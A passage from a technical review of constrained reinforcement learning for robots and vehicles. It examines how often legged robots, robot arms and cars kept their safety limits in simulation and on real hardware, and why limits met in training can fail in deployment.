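| Solo-12 | Torque, joint speed, foot force, collisions and style | Any joint above 3 Nm on 0.5% or 1.7% of steps, over 160 attempts per version | Violation rates for every limit except torque |
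| ANYmal | Joint speed and acceleration, foot position and balance | Speed limit broken 0.0196% of the time and acceleration limit 0.0490%, over 5 minutes | Violation rates for foot position and balance; an unconstrained policy for comparison |
| ETH's wheeled-legged robot | Joint speed, torque and angle, body contact and smoothness of commands | Fewer speed violations than with penalties, in recordings of two movements | Violation rates and number of runs |
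| BRUCE | Energy and left-right symmetry | Average of 1.75 W against a limit of 2.5 W, over ten 10-second runs | Symmetry, battery power and energy use at higher speeds |
| Hound | Torque available at each motor speed | Torque and speed of one leg at 6.5 m/s | How often torque exceeded the recommended peak |
| Ultra-Mobility Vehicle | Power, torque, joint angle, wheel speed and landing speed | No joint reached its angle limit in three flips | Current, power, torque and number of failed attempts |

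## Whether robot arms and mobile manipulators kept their limits

Designers of walking robots can treat almost any contact except at the feet as a fault, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. *SafeStage* (2026), a set of tests for robot manipulation, gives the example of putting a hammer into a bin that already holds something fragile. Whether this is safe depends on the hammer's path, how close it passes to the fragile object, and where everything comes to rest. If a test checked only whether the hammer ended up in the bin, the robot would pass even if it broke the fragile object.

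Many of the limits concern things outside the robot. The tasks in *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) include maximum contact forces and minimum distances to fragile objects and between a robot's two arms. A robot can work out its joint speeds and torques from its motors, but it usually has no force sensors on fragile objects or along the outside of its arm. A simulator can calculate these forces, so a limit that is easy to check in training may be hard to check on the real robot.

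### Pushing objects without toppling them

In *Dynamic object goal pushing with mobile manipulators through model-free constrained reinforcement learning*, Dadiotis, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained an ANYmal quadruped with an arm to push objects across the floor to a chosen position and angle. They used CaT with four reward terms and nine kinds of constraint, one of which limits the object's tilt to 10 degrees.

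The table gives the share of time that the simulated robot broke each limit, averaged over 4,096 runs. Dadiotis and colleagues don't say whether they counted the time when any joint was over its limit or averaged the time across joints.

| Constraint | Maximum termination probability at the end of training | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm joint speed | 0.9 | 0.007% |
| Unwanted collisions | 1 | 0.01% |
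| Arm joint angle | 0.9 | 0.011% |
| Range of arm commands | 0.9 | 0.014% |
| Change in arm commands | 0.05 | 0.032% |
| Range of body commands | 0.2 | 0.059% |
| Arm torque | 0.015 | 0.189% |
| Object tilt | 0.25 | 0.298% |
| Leg torque | 0.01 | 0.473% |

The robot exceeded its torque limits relatively often, but training barely enforced them. Dadiotis and colleagues set the arm's limits at the motors' nominal ratings, which the motors can exceed for short periods. The leg torques depended mainly on a separate walking controller, which they had trained beforehand and left unchanged.

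The object exceeded the tilt limit only 0.298% of the time, or about three steps in a 20-second run, but it toppled in 3.46% of runs, or about 142 of the 4,096. In training, an irrecoverable fall ends the run. If the same rule applied in the test, each fall added only a few moments to the time in violation. The constraint still reduced toppling from 6.93% to 3.46% of runs, and the success rate rose slightly from 90.0% to 91.4%.

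The tilt constraint helped only because one reward term, meant to encourage exploration, drew the end of the arm towards a random point on the object's surface. When Dadiotis and colleagues used the object's centre instead, adding the constraint cut the success rate from 89% to 50%. The robot tipped objects so often at the start that it lost its reward before it could learn to push them.

Dadiotis and colleagues tested seven objects weighing from 2.5 to 13.3 kilograms on the real robot, with success rates between 80% and 93%. They don't give the number of attempts, but the percentages would fit as few as 5 to 14 per object. The hardest limit to keep was the angle of one shoulder joint, because the arm has to reach low and works close to that limit for most of the task. They write that the robot stayed within this limit throughout their tests, but they report no violation rates for any limit.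 A motion-capture system tracked the object's position and tilt, so they could have counted how often it leaned more than 10 degrees.

### A force limit learned in empty space

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Arm-Constrained Curriculum Learning for Loco-Manipulation of the Wheel-Legged Robot*, put a six-joint arm on a robot with two wheeled legs. They trained it with three costs:

- how far the arm's joints go beyond their permitted angles
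- the distance between the centre of the arm and the centre of the body, because a long reach can tip the robot over
- the total force on the arm's links, which should stay near zero unless the arm hits something.

The paper doesn't give the limits set on these costs. In training, the robot had to drive at a commanded speed while its gripper followed a target, so any force on the arm was accidental. The real robot then opened doors and turned the knob of a fan, with an operator steering it by remote control, and it also chased and caught a relay baton. These tasks require the arm to push or pull, and training a policy only to avoid force doesn't teach it how much force a door handle can take.

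Wang and colleagues do not report the number of attempts, success rate or violation rate for the physical robot. They compared the policy with one trained on rewards alone. With the constraints, most arm joints were less likely to exceed their limits, but the joint next to the gripper seemed to exceed its limits more often. The reward already included penalties for leaving the permitted angles, so the comparison shows the effect of adding constraints to those penalties, not of replacing the penalties with constraints.

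### When breaking a limit makes a penalty cheaper

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* reports violation rates in more detail, but only in simulation. The robot, a Unitree Go2 quadruped with a small arm on its back, has to bring its gripper to a chosen position and angle under lunar gravity.

The team used CaT and found that it weakens penalties when the robot violates a limit. CaT multiplies the whole reward, including penalties, by $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the termination probability. Suppose a movement earns 0.5 points for the task and loses 0.8 for using too much power, a total of −0.3. If it also breaks a soft limit and $\delta$ is 0.25, the power penalty shrinks to 0.6 and the total improves to −0.225. If it breaks a hard limit, $\delta$ is 1 and the total improves to zero. Violent movements that use a lot of power are also the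 most likely to exceed a torque or speed limit, so the power penalty shrinks most for the movements it is meant to discourage.

Chane-Sane and colleagues had already required the reward not to be negative. The lunar team requires this of every term. Instead of subtracting points for power $P$, they add a bonus of

$$\exp(-P/\mu),$$

which is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards zero as power rises. The constant $\mu$ sets how fast it falls. A violation can then only reduce the score. This is a sensible precaution, though somewhat stricter than necessary, because a violation also reduces any total that is positive, even if some of its terms are negative. The bonuses also tighten every constraint, as adding a fixed offset to the reward does. The experiments compare different sets of constraints but not the two kinds of reward, so they don't show how much the change matters in practice.

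In 5,000 ten-second simulated runs on easy ground, the robot never fell, landed too hard, or hit anything with any part of its body except its feet. Its knees exceeded their torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without the soft constraints.

The robot exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. Some targets were 2.5 metres away and each run lasted ten seconds, so the robot could reach the farthest ones without breaking the limit only by moving at top permitted speed for the whole run. CaT let it exceed the limit to complete the task. Keeping the limit would require longer runs or closer targets.

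The study provides little evidence about robot arms, because its arm's only constraint was to avoid collisions. The arm moved only through free space, so the team left its joint limits to a low-level controller. They write that tasks involving contact would need limits on the arm's forces and torques.

### SafeVLA's five costs

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bed", into robot actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one with Lagrange multipliers. They started from a model that had learned by imitating expert runs in simulated homes, and gave it three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in sequence. Five kinds of event had a cost:

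- **Corner:** the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- **Blind spot:** it hits something that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
- **Fragile collection:** it damages or moves fragile things near its target.
- **Critical point:** it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous, such as a hot stove.

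The simulator labels these events automatically. To detect a corner, for example, it counts the reachable and unreachable points on the map around the robot. If few are reachable and the robot has collided with something, it records a violation. To detect a blind spot, it checks whether the object that the robot hit is missing from the current image but on a list of recently seen objects. Each violation counts as one point, whatever the damage. A robot in a real home has no complete map or list of every object it touches, so these labels are hard to reproduce outside the simulator.

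The table gives results in simulation, where cost is the average number of violations per run. The limit was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a version of the same model trained only to complete the task. For finding objects, the limit was about 2.3 violations per run.

| Task | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost | FLaRe with a fixed penalty: success | FLaRe with a fixed penalty: cost | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost |
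|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 82% | 12.4 | 75% | 4.8 | 87% | 1.9 |
| Pick up | 91% | 7.1 | 92% | 7.5 | 93% | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61% | 43.4 | 45% | 18.2 | 64% | 8.1 |

SafeVLA cut the combined cost by 84% compared with FLaRe and succeeded slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalty weights, but none that kept the cost within the limit succeeded as often as SafeVLA. On the longest task, SafeVLA still had eight violations per run, which would be a lot for a robot in a home kitchen.

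The average cost of finding objects also exceeded the limit of 2.3 when Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the simulated homes. It rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, which is still far below FLaRe's cost in the original homes.

#### Mostly a safer driver

Most of the improvement came from moving around the home more carefully. In a breakdown by type, corners and blind spots caused 96% of FLaRe's violations and 92% of SafeVLA's. Damage to fragile collections fell from 0.25 to 0.025 violations per run, and critical points from 0.22 to 0.055. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065, although Zhang and colleagues write that costs fell in every category. (They did all fall compared with the original model, before any reinforcement learning.)

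Zhang and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4 to identify five new types of unsafe behaviour, such as getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's cost for these was 95% lower than FLaRe's, and Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that SafeVLA had learned general caution. However, the original costs already covered at least 95% of the events in each new category, so the test shows little about dangers the model had not encountered in training.

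*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a low cost can also mean that the run ended early. Early endings can't easily explain SafeVLA's main results, because SafeVLA completed more tasks than FLaRe. They may explain part of another result. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models practically impossible tasks, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations and FLaRe 72, but SafeVLA often stopped moving when it found no solution. Stopping is a good response to an impossible task, but it doesn't show that the robot can work safely.

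Zhang and colleagues then ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up an object. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They published videos but did not give the number of attempts, the success rate or the number of violations. A separate program converted the camera images into object positions, so the test also left out much of the difficulty of working from images.

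### Seven methods on real arms

*SafeDojo* (2026) has the best hardware comparison, testing a new constrained method against SafeVLA and five others. Its team trained the policy inside a video model that predicts what the camera will see after each action. A small network estimates the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle at each step, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average probability over a run's 16 riskiest steps below 0.2. The team trained the video model and the small network on simulated runs, 1,500 for each group of tasks, and half of the runs included collisions that the simulator had labelled.

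SafeDojo then tested seven methods on real Franka arms. The five tasks included putting a bowl on a plate and bread in a toaster, with a box in the robot's way. Each method had ten attempts at each task. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts.

| Method | How it deals with collisions | Successes in 50 attempts | Successes in which the robot touched the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitates collision-free examples | 10 | 5 |
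| AEGIS | Filters actions while the robot runs | 9 | 1 |
| PPO | Has no collision cost | 18 | 11 |
| WMPO | Has no collision cost | 26 | 17 |
| WoVR | Has no collision cost | 33 | 22 |
| SafeVLA | Has a constraint in training | 20 | 2 |
| SafeDojo | Has a constraint in training | 38 | 3 |

The arm touched the box in 5 of 58 successes with the two constrained methods, and in 50 of 77 with the three reinforcement learning methods that had no collision cost. This large difference is good evidence that what a policy learns about collisions in simulation can carry over to a real arm. It doesn't show that constraints work better than penalties, because none of the seven methods was trained with a fixed penalty for collisions.

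*VLSA* (2025) argues that safety training alone leaves a robot's behaviour dependent on an unpredictable network, and it proposes a control-barrier filter called AEGIS. The filter prevented contact in all but one of the robot's successful runs, but the robot completed only nine tasks. In simulated tests with obstacles close to the target object, the robot collided in 18.5% of runs and completed 32% of tasks with AEGIS, compared with 27% and 64.5% with SafeDojo.

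In the same simulated tests, SafeVLA collided in 29% of runs, only slightly more than SafeDojo. SafeDojo's advantage in completing tasks safely therefore came mainly from completing more tasks. At the end of training, SafeDojo's predicted cost was about 0.10, half the limit, yet more than a quarter of its simulated runs included a collision. The limit applies to a network's estimate of the risk, and the team acknowledges that meeting it doesn't show that the real robot meets its constraint.

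The multiplier's starting value also needed tuning. On one simulated task, the share of safe successes was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, and 26% with 0.6. Training consisted of only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value.

SafeDojo's labels record only whether the arm touched an obstacle, and its team lists the lack of contact-force data as a limitation. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces hand-made cost labels with scores from a vision-language model, which judges images against written criteria. Its cumulative cost was 57% lower on average than in earlier work across five benchmarks. Scoring images this way could make spilled drinks or fallen cups much easier to label, but an image rarely shows how hard a gripper is squeezing.

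### How many attempts a contact limit needs

Ten attempts per task are enough to show that one method hits the box far more often than another, but too few to measure a low collision rate. SafeDojo's arm touched the box in 3 of 38 successful runs, so its true rate among successful runs could plausibly be as high as one in five. The team also doesn't report contacts in failed attempts. SafeDojo failed 12 times, so the arm could have touched the box in 3 to 15 of its 50 attempts. SafeVLA failed 30 times, so its range is 2 to 32.

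A team would need about 300 attempts without contact to show with 95% confidence that a robot touches an obstacle in fewer than 1% of attempts. If each attempt took a minute and someone had to reset the table by hand every time, testing each method would take at least a full day. Having a second robot do the resetting, as in the air hockey experiment, makes this easier.

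## Whether vehicles kept their limits

A robot arm that touches an obstacle in 1% of its attempts may still be useful, but a car that hit something on 1% of its trips would be far too dangerous for traffic. Under many published reward functions for driving, such a car, or a much worse one, would still score higher than a car that stays parked. Researchers have tried to fix this with constraints in simulated traffic, on model-sized cars and on full-size cars, but they have published far fewer violation counts for the physical cars than for the simulated ones.

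### What a crash costs in reward points

Suppose a simulated car earns one point per metre and loses 1,000 points per collision. If it crashes once every 2 kilometres, it earns 2,000 points between crashes and loses 1,000, so it still does better than a parked car, which scores zero. At one crash per kilometre, it would break even. With a penalty of $P$ points, driving scores better than parking for any car that covers more than $P$ metres between crashes.

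Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, extended this calculation to rewards with other terms, such as a bonus for arriving. In their example, a car scores 10 points for completing a 1-kilometre trip, −10 for crashing halfway and −5 for staying parked. One completed trip and three crashes total −20 points, the same as staying parked four times. The car covers 1 kilometre on the completed trip and half a kilometre before each crash, so it crashes once every 0.83 kilometres on average. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that should drive rather than stay parked.

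Knox and colleagues then examined nine published rewards. Under seven of them, crashing halfway along a route scores higher than staying parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per metre and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, so a crash halfway along a 1-kilometre route scores about 501 points. Another of the seven was written for a racing video game, where a crash matters less. Under the strictest of the nine, driving scores the same as staying parked when the car crashes about once per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the rate they estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

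Some newer reward functions have the same flaw. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 points per unit of forward distance and deducts 5 for a collision. On any route longer than about seven units, a car that crashes halfway scores more than one that stays parked.

Raising the penalty can make it harder for a policy to learn to drive. The drunk teenagers crashed about once every 2,000 kilometres, so with a reward of one point per metre, the crash penalty would have to be 2 million points to make a policy match even that rate. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and with a penalty this large it may learn only to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. A Lagrange multiplier works in a similar way, but it stops rising when the collision rate reaches the limit, whereas their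 penalty would stop at a value chosen in advance.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a penalty for collisions alone scores a near miss the same as a safe drive. A limit on collisions has the same problem if its cost is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. An engineer can instead limit something that changes before a crash. *Adaptive Autopilot* (2024) rewards a car for following the vehicle in front as a human driver would, and constrains it to keep a safe following distance. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) limits how fast a racing car rotates and the angle at which it slips sideways. It derives both limits from the car's dynamics and adjusts a multiplier for each.

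### Simulated traffic

Most research on reinforcement learning for driving has not gone beyond simulation. In *Integrated Decision and Control for High-Level Automated Vehicles by Mixed Policy Gradient*, Guan, Tang and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to rewards that treat avoiding collisions as one aim among several, so the policy is not strictly safe. Several studies of constraints have also not gone beyond simulation.

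#### Merging among different drivers

Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, compared an engineered reward with constraints in a simulated merging task, varying how likely other drivers were to cooperate and how they did so. A reward engineered for one kind of traffic did not always produce the best behaviour in another. The constrained algorithms, using a simple reward and a simple cost, remained safe and efficient without retuning.

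This test resembles KAIST's test of moving a set-up to a heavier robot, but it changes the traffic instead of the vehicle. It is useful because an engineer can't control how other people drive. However, an engineer could also tune one reward on a mixture of cooperative and uncooperative drivers, which would be a stronger baseline to compare with constraints than a reward tuned for only one kind of traffic.

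#### Long- and short-term constraints

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a limit on total cost lets a car enter dangerous situations along the way. They keep this limit as a long-term constraint and add a short-term one. They define danger by speed, heading and time to collision, and a separate network judges whether the car avoids it during each stretch of five time steps. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

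The policy was trained on 20 random road maps in the MetaDrive simulator and tested on 20 new ones. Each collision or departure from the lane added one point to the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, while EPO uses a fixed penalty factor.

| Method | Reached the destination | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 71% | 15.25 |
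| EPO | 73% | 4.29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The new method did best on both measures but still averaged more than one collision or lane departure per drive. In a separate test at a simulated intersection, the car arrived in all 50 runs but still had an average cost of 0.64, or 32 points in total. EPO had a lower cost there and at a roundabout, although it arrived less often. Hu and colleagues explain that other vehicles hit their more cautious car while it waited to give way.

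Even with the constraints, the reward still needed the usual tuning. It had four weighted terms for distance, speed, change of heading and steering, plus a bonus for arriving and a 5-point penalty for leaving the lane. Leaving the lane therefore counted against the policy in both the reward and the cost.

#### Traffic rules

Traffic rules can also serve as constraints once they are written in a form a computer can check. A speed limit is the easiest case because it is already a number. *DRIVE* (2025) infers constraints from recorded driving and compares several methods on inD, a collection of traffic recordings from German intersections. On the first recording, the constrained algorithm CPO broke the limits on speed and vehicle dynamics 2.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for an unconstrained method. On the second, CPO's rate was slightly higher than the unconstrained method's, at 5.6% compared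 with 5.3%.

None of the methods ever broke the acceleration limit. Even the unconstrained method kept to it, so CPO's success here does not show whether constraints help.

Recorded traffic is more realistic than vehicles that follow a simulator's rules, but recorded drivers can't react to the simulated car. If the simulated car pulls out in front of a recorded car, the recorded car continues as it did in the recording.

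### Lane keeping with CRLLK

*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the simplest examples of constrained driving. Earlier lane-keeping policies were trained with a weighted reward that combined distance travelled, position in the lane and collisions. The right weights depended on the road, and finding them took repeated searches in a slow simulator. *CRLLK* rewards only distance travelled and turns the other two aims into constraints. The car must average at most 5 centimetres from the lane centre and at most one collision per 50 drives.

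At each time step, the policy learns from

$$\hat r = d - \lambda_1 c_{\text{lane}} - \lambda_2 c_{\text{coll}},$$

where $d$ is the forward distance, $c_{\text{lane}}$ is the distance from the lane centre, and $c_{\text{coll}}$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The program learns the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ along with the policy, using the multiplier rule described earlier. (The printed rule has the same sign error as the one in *ECO*.) Gao and colleagues update the policy and the multipliers together because training the policy fully before each change of multiplier would take too long in a detailed simulator.

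They compared this method with ordinary PPO and a fixed reward on a small simulated loop, averaging results over 100 test drives and two training runs. The policy chooses from a short list of actions in the discrete version and from any value within a range in the continuous version.

| | Limit | CRLLK, discrete | PPO, discrete | CRLLK, continuous | PPO, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 5 cm | 6.6 cm | 9.9 cm | 3.1 cm | 10.4 cm |
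| Collisions per drive | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Total distance reward | – | 69.0 | 46.6 | 62.4 | 51.3 |

Both constrained versions went further than PPO and crashed less, but neither kept both its limits. The discrete version broke both, with more than eight times the permitted number of collisions. The continuous version stayed close enough to the lane centre but had two and a half times the permitted number of collisions. Gao and colleagues rightly present these results as a significant improvement, but they don't discuss the broken limits.

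One possible reason for the excess collisions is that such a low limit is hard to learn from. With one collision allowed in 50 drives, it takes hundreds of drives to distinguish a policy that meets the limit from one that crashes twice as often. Lane deviation is easier to learn from because it is measured at every time step.

Gao and colleagues also tried a looser lane limit of 7.5 centimetres with the discrete version. The car turned less, strayed further from the centre and covered more distance. An engineer can therefore use the limit to choose between precise and fast driving, even if the policy doesn't meet it exactly.

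The claim that CRLLK removes the need to tune weights for each road has less support. The published comparison covers one track and omits how much the fixed reward had been tuned.

#### The Duckiebot test

After training in simulation, the policy drove a Duckiebot, a small robot car with a camera, on three real tracks: a small loop, a zigzag track, and a loop with obstacles. Gao and colleagues write that the robot adapted to differences in lighting and obstacles and drove smoothly.

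The paper refers readers to a video for the results and doesn't give the number of runs, the average distance from the lane centre or the number of collisions on the real tracks. The test shows that the policy can drive a real vehicle, but not whether the vehicle kept either limit. A camera above the track would have been enough to measure both.

### Racing cars at one-tenth scale

Racing is a harder test because the fastest line around a track passes close to its edges. Many researchers use F1TENTH, a model racing car one-tenth the size of a real one. In *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Racing With Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the car in simulation with two constrained algorithms. They also added a shield that lowers the commanded speed when the car is at risk of rolling over.

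The real car completed the track at up to 4 metres per second without hitting the boundaries, and the policy needed no further training. But the shield was part of the method, so this result doesn't show that the constraints were enough on their own. A policy that takes corners too fast could still look safe if the shield slows the car down every time.

#### A supervisor on a real car

*Integration of Robust Control with Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Vehicle Motion* (Lelkó, Németh and colleagues, 2023) provides a clearer test of enforcement because it compares a learned policy with and without a supervisor. The policy was trained with ordinary penalties for straying from the centre line, pointing the wrong way and cornering too hard.

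The supervisor also has a conventional controller, designed to remain stable despite limited disturbances. The car receives $u_R + \Delta$, where $u_R$ is this controller's command. The supervisor chooses $\Delta$ to bring the sum as close as it can to the learned policy's command, $u_L$, much as a barrier filter does, while keeping $\Delta$ within a fixed range and the car's predicted distance from the centre line within its limit. If no value of $\Delta$ meets both conditions, the conventional controller takes over and the car slows down as much as possible.

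In simulation, the learned policy exceeded the distance limit three times when it drove alone, and never with the supervisor. The supervised lap took 62.6 seconds instead of 60.0. On a real track marked out with buoys, the policy alone completed one lap and left the track on the second. The supervised car completed both laps but had a 9.5% longer lap time. It was safer mainly because the supervisor slowed it down in the corners.

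This is only one comparison over two laps, but it is more informative than a successful run alone because the run without the supervisor failed. It also shows a trade-off between safety and speed, which depends largely on the allowed range for $\Delta$. A wide range lets the learned policy drive faster but requires a more cautious conventional controller to cope with larger changes.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports a similar result on an F1TENTH car. The learned policy drove into an obstacle without a safety shield, but with the shield it avoided it and reached its goal. The shield relies on a simple model of the car, so the researchers first recorded the real car's movements and used them to set the model's margins for error. Neither study tested whether constrained training would have prevented the failure.

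### Full-size cars at intersections

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have tested constrained policies on full-size cars in at least three studies. In all three, the car drove through an intersection, but in the first two the other traffic was simulated.

#### Virtual traffic around a real car

*Integrated Decision and Control* (2021) divides driving into two parts. A planner proposes several paths using only the road layout. A policy trained under constraints then follows a path while avoiding other vehicles, and a second network predicts which path will work best. The method represents each vehicle by two circles and requires their centres to stay at least 5 metres from those of any other vehicle. It applies the same kind of constraint at a red light by placing two imaginary vehicles on the stop line.

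Training uses a penalty that grows by 10% every 10,000 updates, so after 200,000 updates it is between six and seven times as large. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty never decreases, even when the car is well within its limits. While the car drives, a safety shield also corrects unsafe actions.

The study compared this system with two others in 100 simulated crossings.

| | Constrained system | Reward and penalty only | Rule-based planner |
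|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Red lights ignored | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Average crossing time | 7.9 s | 6.7 s | 24.4 s |

The reward-based policy earned 100 points for a safe crossing and lost 100 for a collision, so trying to cross gains points on average whenever the chance of a collision is below 50%. A policy that collides in 31 of 100 attempts and crosses safely in the rest still averages 38 points per attempt. The reward as described also had no penalty for ignoring red lights.

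The constrained system was almost as fast and had no collisions, so the whole system was much safer than a policy with a poor reward. But it also had a planner, a model of the car and a safety shield, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the constraints.

For the road test, the researchers ran the system in a Changan CS55 SUV at a real intersection. Legal requirements kept them from using the real traffic and signals, so a simulator supplied both. The car crossed the intersection nine times, three times each turning left, going straight and turning right, and the researchers reported no collisions or traffic offences.

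The real car steered and braked with real tyres, which is a better test than simulation alone. In further runs, a person twice turned the steering wheel during a left turn, and the system corrected the car's course each time. When the researchers added errors to the measured positions, small errors had little effect, but larger ones made the steering less steady. The simulator had the exact position of every virtual vehicle, so the test did not cover detecting other road users.

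#### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, used the same model of car and again surrounded it with virtual vehicles. They used a control-barrier condition like those in run-time filters, but only to train the policy. With $h$ negative when the car is safe and zero at the limit, the policy must satisfy

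$$h(s_{t+m}) \le (1-\alpha)^m h(s_t).$$

Here $m$ is 3 because steering and acceleration take a few steps to affect the distance to other vehicles. With the starting value of 0.1 for $\alpha$, the car may use up at most 27% of its remaining margin in three steps. The program adjusts $\alpha$ during training if the policy can't meet this requirement.

In simulation, Ma and colleagues' measure of violations during training averaged 0.169 for their method, compared with 0.646 for CPO, a reduction of 74%. The policy also followed its planned path less well. They write in their introduction that a policy can learn this way without breaking the actual safety constraints, but they concede in their conclusion that violations still happened because the program solves the constrained problem only approximately.

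They then tested the real car in nine traffic situations, where it slowed down, stopped, accelerated or steered around the virtual vehicles. They describe these manoeuvres but give no violation measure for the car, so the 74% reduction applies only to the simulation.

#### Real pedestrians and cyclists

The third Tsinghua study had the most realistic test. Guan and colleagues worked with the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi and put their policy in a Volvo XC60 with DiDi's self-driving system. They replaced the modules that predict traffic, plan a route through it and control the car, but kept those for perception, positioning and maps. The car drove through a real intersection with working traffic lights, among real cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

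The policy had been trained with a cost for coming too close to other road users or the road edge, and the limit on that cost was zero. As in the first study, a growing penalty enforced the limit during training. The reward still had nine weighted terms, including terms for staying on the path, keeping the right speed and steering smoothly.

Guan and colleagues designed 32 traffic scenarios. In one, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic while six pedestrians and three cyclists used the crossing on the road it was turning into. The researchers had decided in advance which vehicles would give way, and that no pedestrian or cyclist would. The car stopped for the first oncoming vehicle, turned in front of the second and waited for everyone on the crossing.

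The safety, decision-failure and traffic-rule measures were all zero in every scenario. This is the best evidence from the three studies because the car had to detect and avoid real people. The policy took an average of 13 milliseconds to choose an action, which is fast enough for real-time control.

Thirty-two successful scenarios are too few to establish a low crash rate. A car with a 9% chance of failing each scenario would get through all of them about one time in 20. The scenarios also took place at a single intersection, and Guan and colleagues didn't test an unconstrained policy in them for comparison. Such a test would be hard to justify with real pedestrians but possible with virtual traffic.

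### Driverless-car operators

DiDi, which develops driverless cars, helped test constrained reinforcement learning on its own vehicle platform, and two of the study's authors worked for the company. The experiment doesn't show whether DiDi later used the method in a commercial service.

The figures that regulators collect from operators can't settle this either. California requires companies to report collisions and how often a test car's self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that these figures leave out how difficult the driving was. A cautious safety driver can also prevent collisions by taking over often, which lowers the number of collisions but raises the number of takeovers.

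Both figures describe the whole vehicle, including its sensors, software and any safety driver, so they can't show whether a trained policy kept a cost limit. To show that, an operator would have to publish the limit used in training and how often the policy's own commands would have broken it without intervention from a supervisor or safety driver.

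## Why limits kept in simulation can fail on the machine

The quadruped ANYmal broke its joint-speed limit about 16 times more often on real ground than in simulation. A CMDP does not rule this out, because it limits only the expected cost, in a simulator, of the network being trained. A real robot can still break a limit because the constraint applies to an average, because the simulator is inaccurate, or because the robot runs a different network. Engineers who lack the right sensor may never notice the breach.

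### Averages that hide bad runs

Suppose a limit allows an average cost of 25 per run. A policy with a cost of 500 in one run out of 20 and zero in the rest averages 25, so it meets the limit, and constrained training does not favor a policy with a cost of 25 in every run. The mobile manipulator that pushed objects came close to this pattern in simulation: the object leaned too far only 0.3% of the time but toppled in 3.5% of runs.

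Domain randomisation also averages the violation rate over the simulated copies. Say the limit allows a joint to exceed its torque rating on up to 2% of steps, and one copy in ten walks on a slippery floor. If the violation rate is 15% on the slippery floor and 0.5% elsewhere, the average is 1.95% and the policy meets its limit. A real robot that works all day in a wet kitchen would exceed the torque rating on 15% of its steps.

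### Small errors in the simulator

Delay is the easiest error to quantify. If a joint turns at 10 radians per second and the real command arrives 20 milliseconds later than the simulated one, the joint travels an extra 0.2 radians before it responds. If the simulator overstates friction, a policy can rely on grip that the real floor doesn't provide. The quadruped Hound ran more slowly on its treadmill when its training left out the real motor limit, because the simulation overstated the torque its motors could produce.

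Optimisation makes these errors more dangerous, because the policy with the highest reward often uses its whole cost budget, leaving no margin for error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a robot chooses between two actions. With the error in the paper's formulas set to 5 percentage points, the first action leads to a rewarding but costly state 55% of the time in every simulator, and the second does so 50% of the time. In reality, the figures are 60% and 55%. The limit allows the robot to reach that state 55% of the time, so training picks the first action, which breaks the limit on the real robot. The second action would have stayed within it. Training on many simulators doesn't help, because they all err in the same direction.

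### Conditions outside the training range

Domain randomisation covers only what the engineer thought to vary. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) examined how other changes affect constraints in an early study, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They trained policies to meet their limits on simulated tasks, then changed the physics, for instance by lengthening a pole the policy had to balance. The further the physics moved from the training conditions, the more the cost exceeded its limit.

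In *SPiDR*, five of six simulated tests changed quantities that had stayed fixed in training, such as body mass, floor friction or the length of a torso. The sixth used a model car whose training simulator left out the forces between tyre and ground. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation exceeded the limit in all six.

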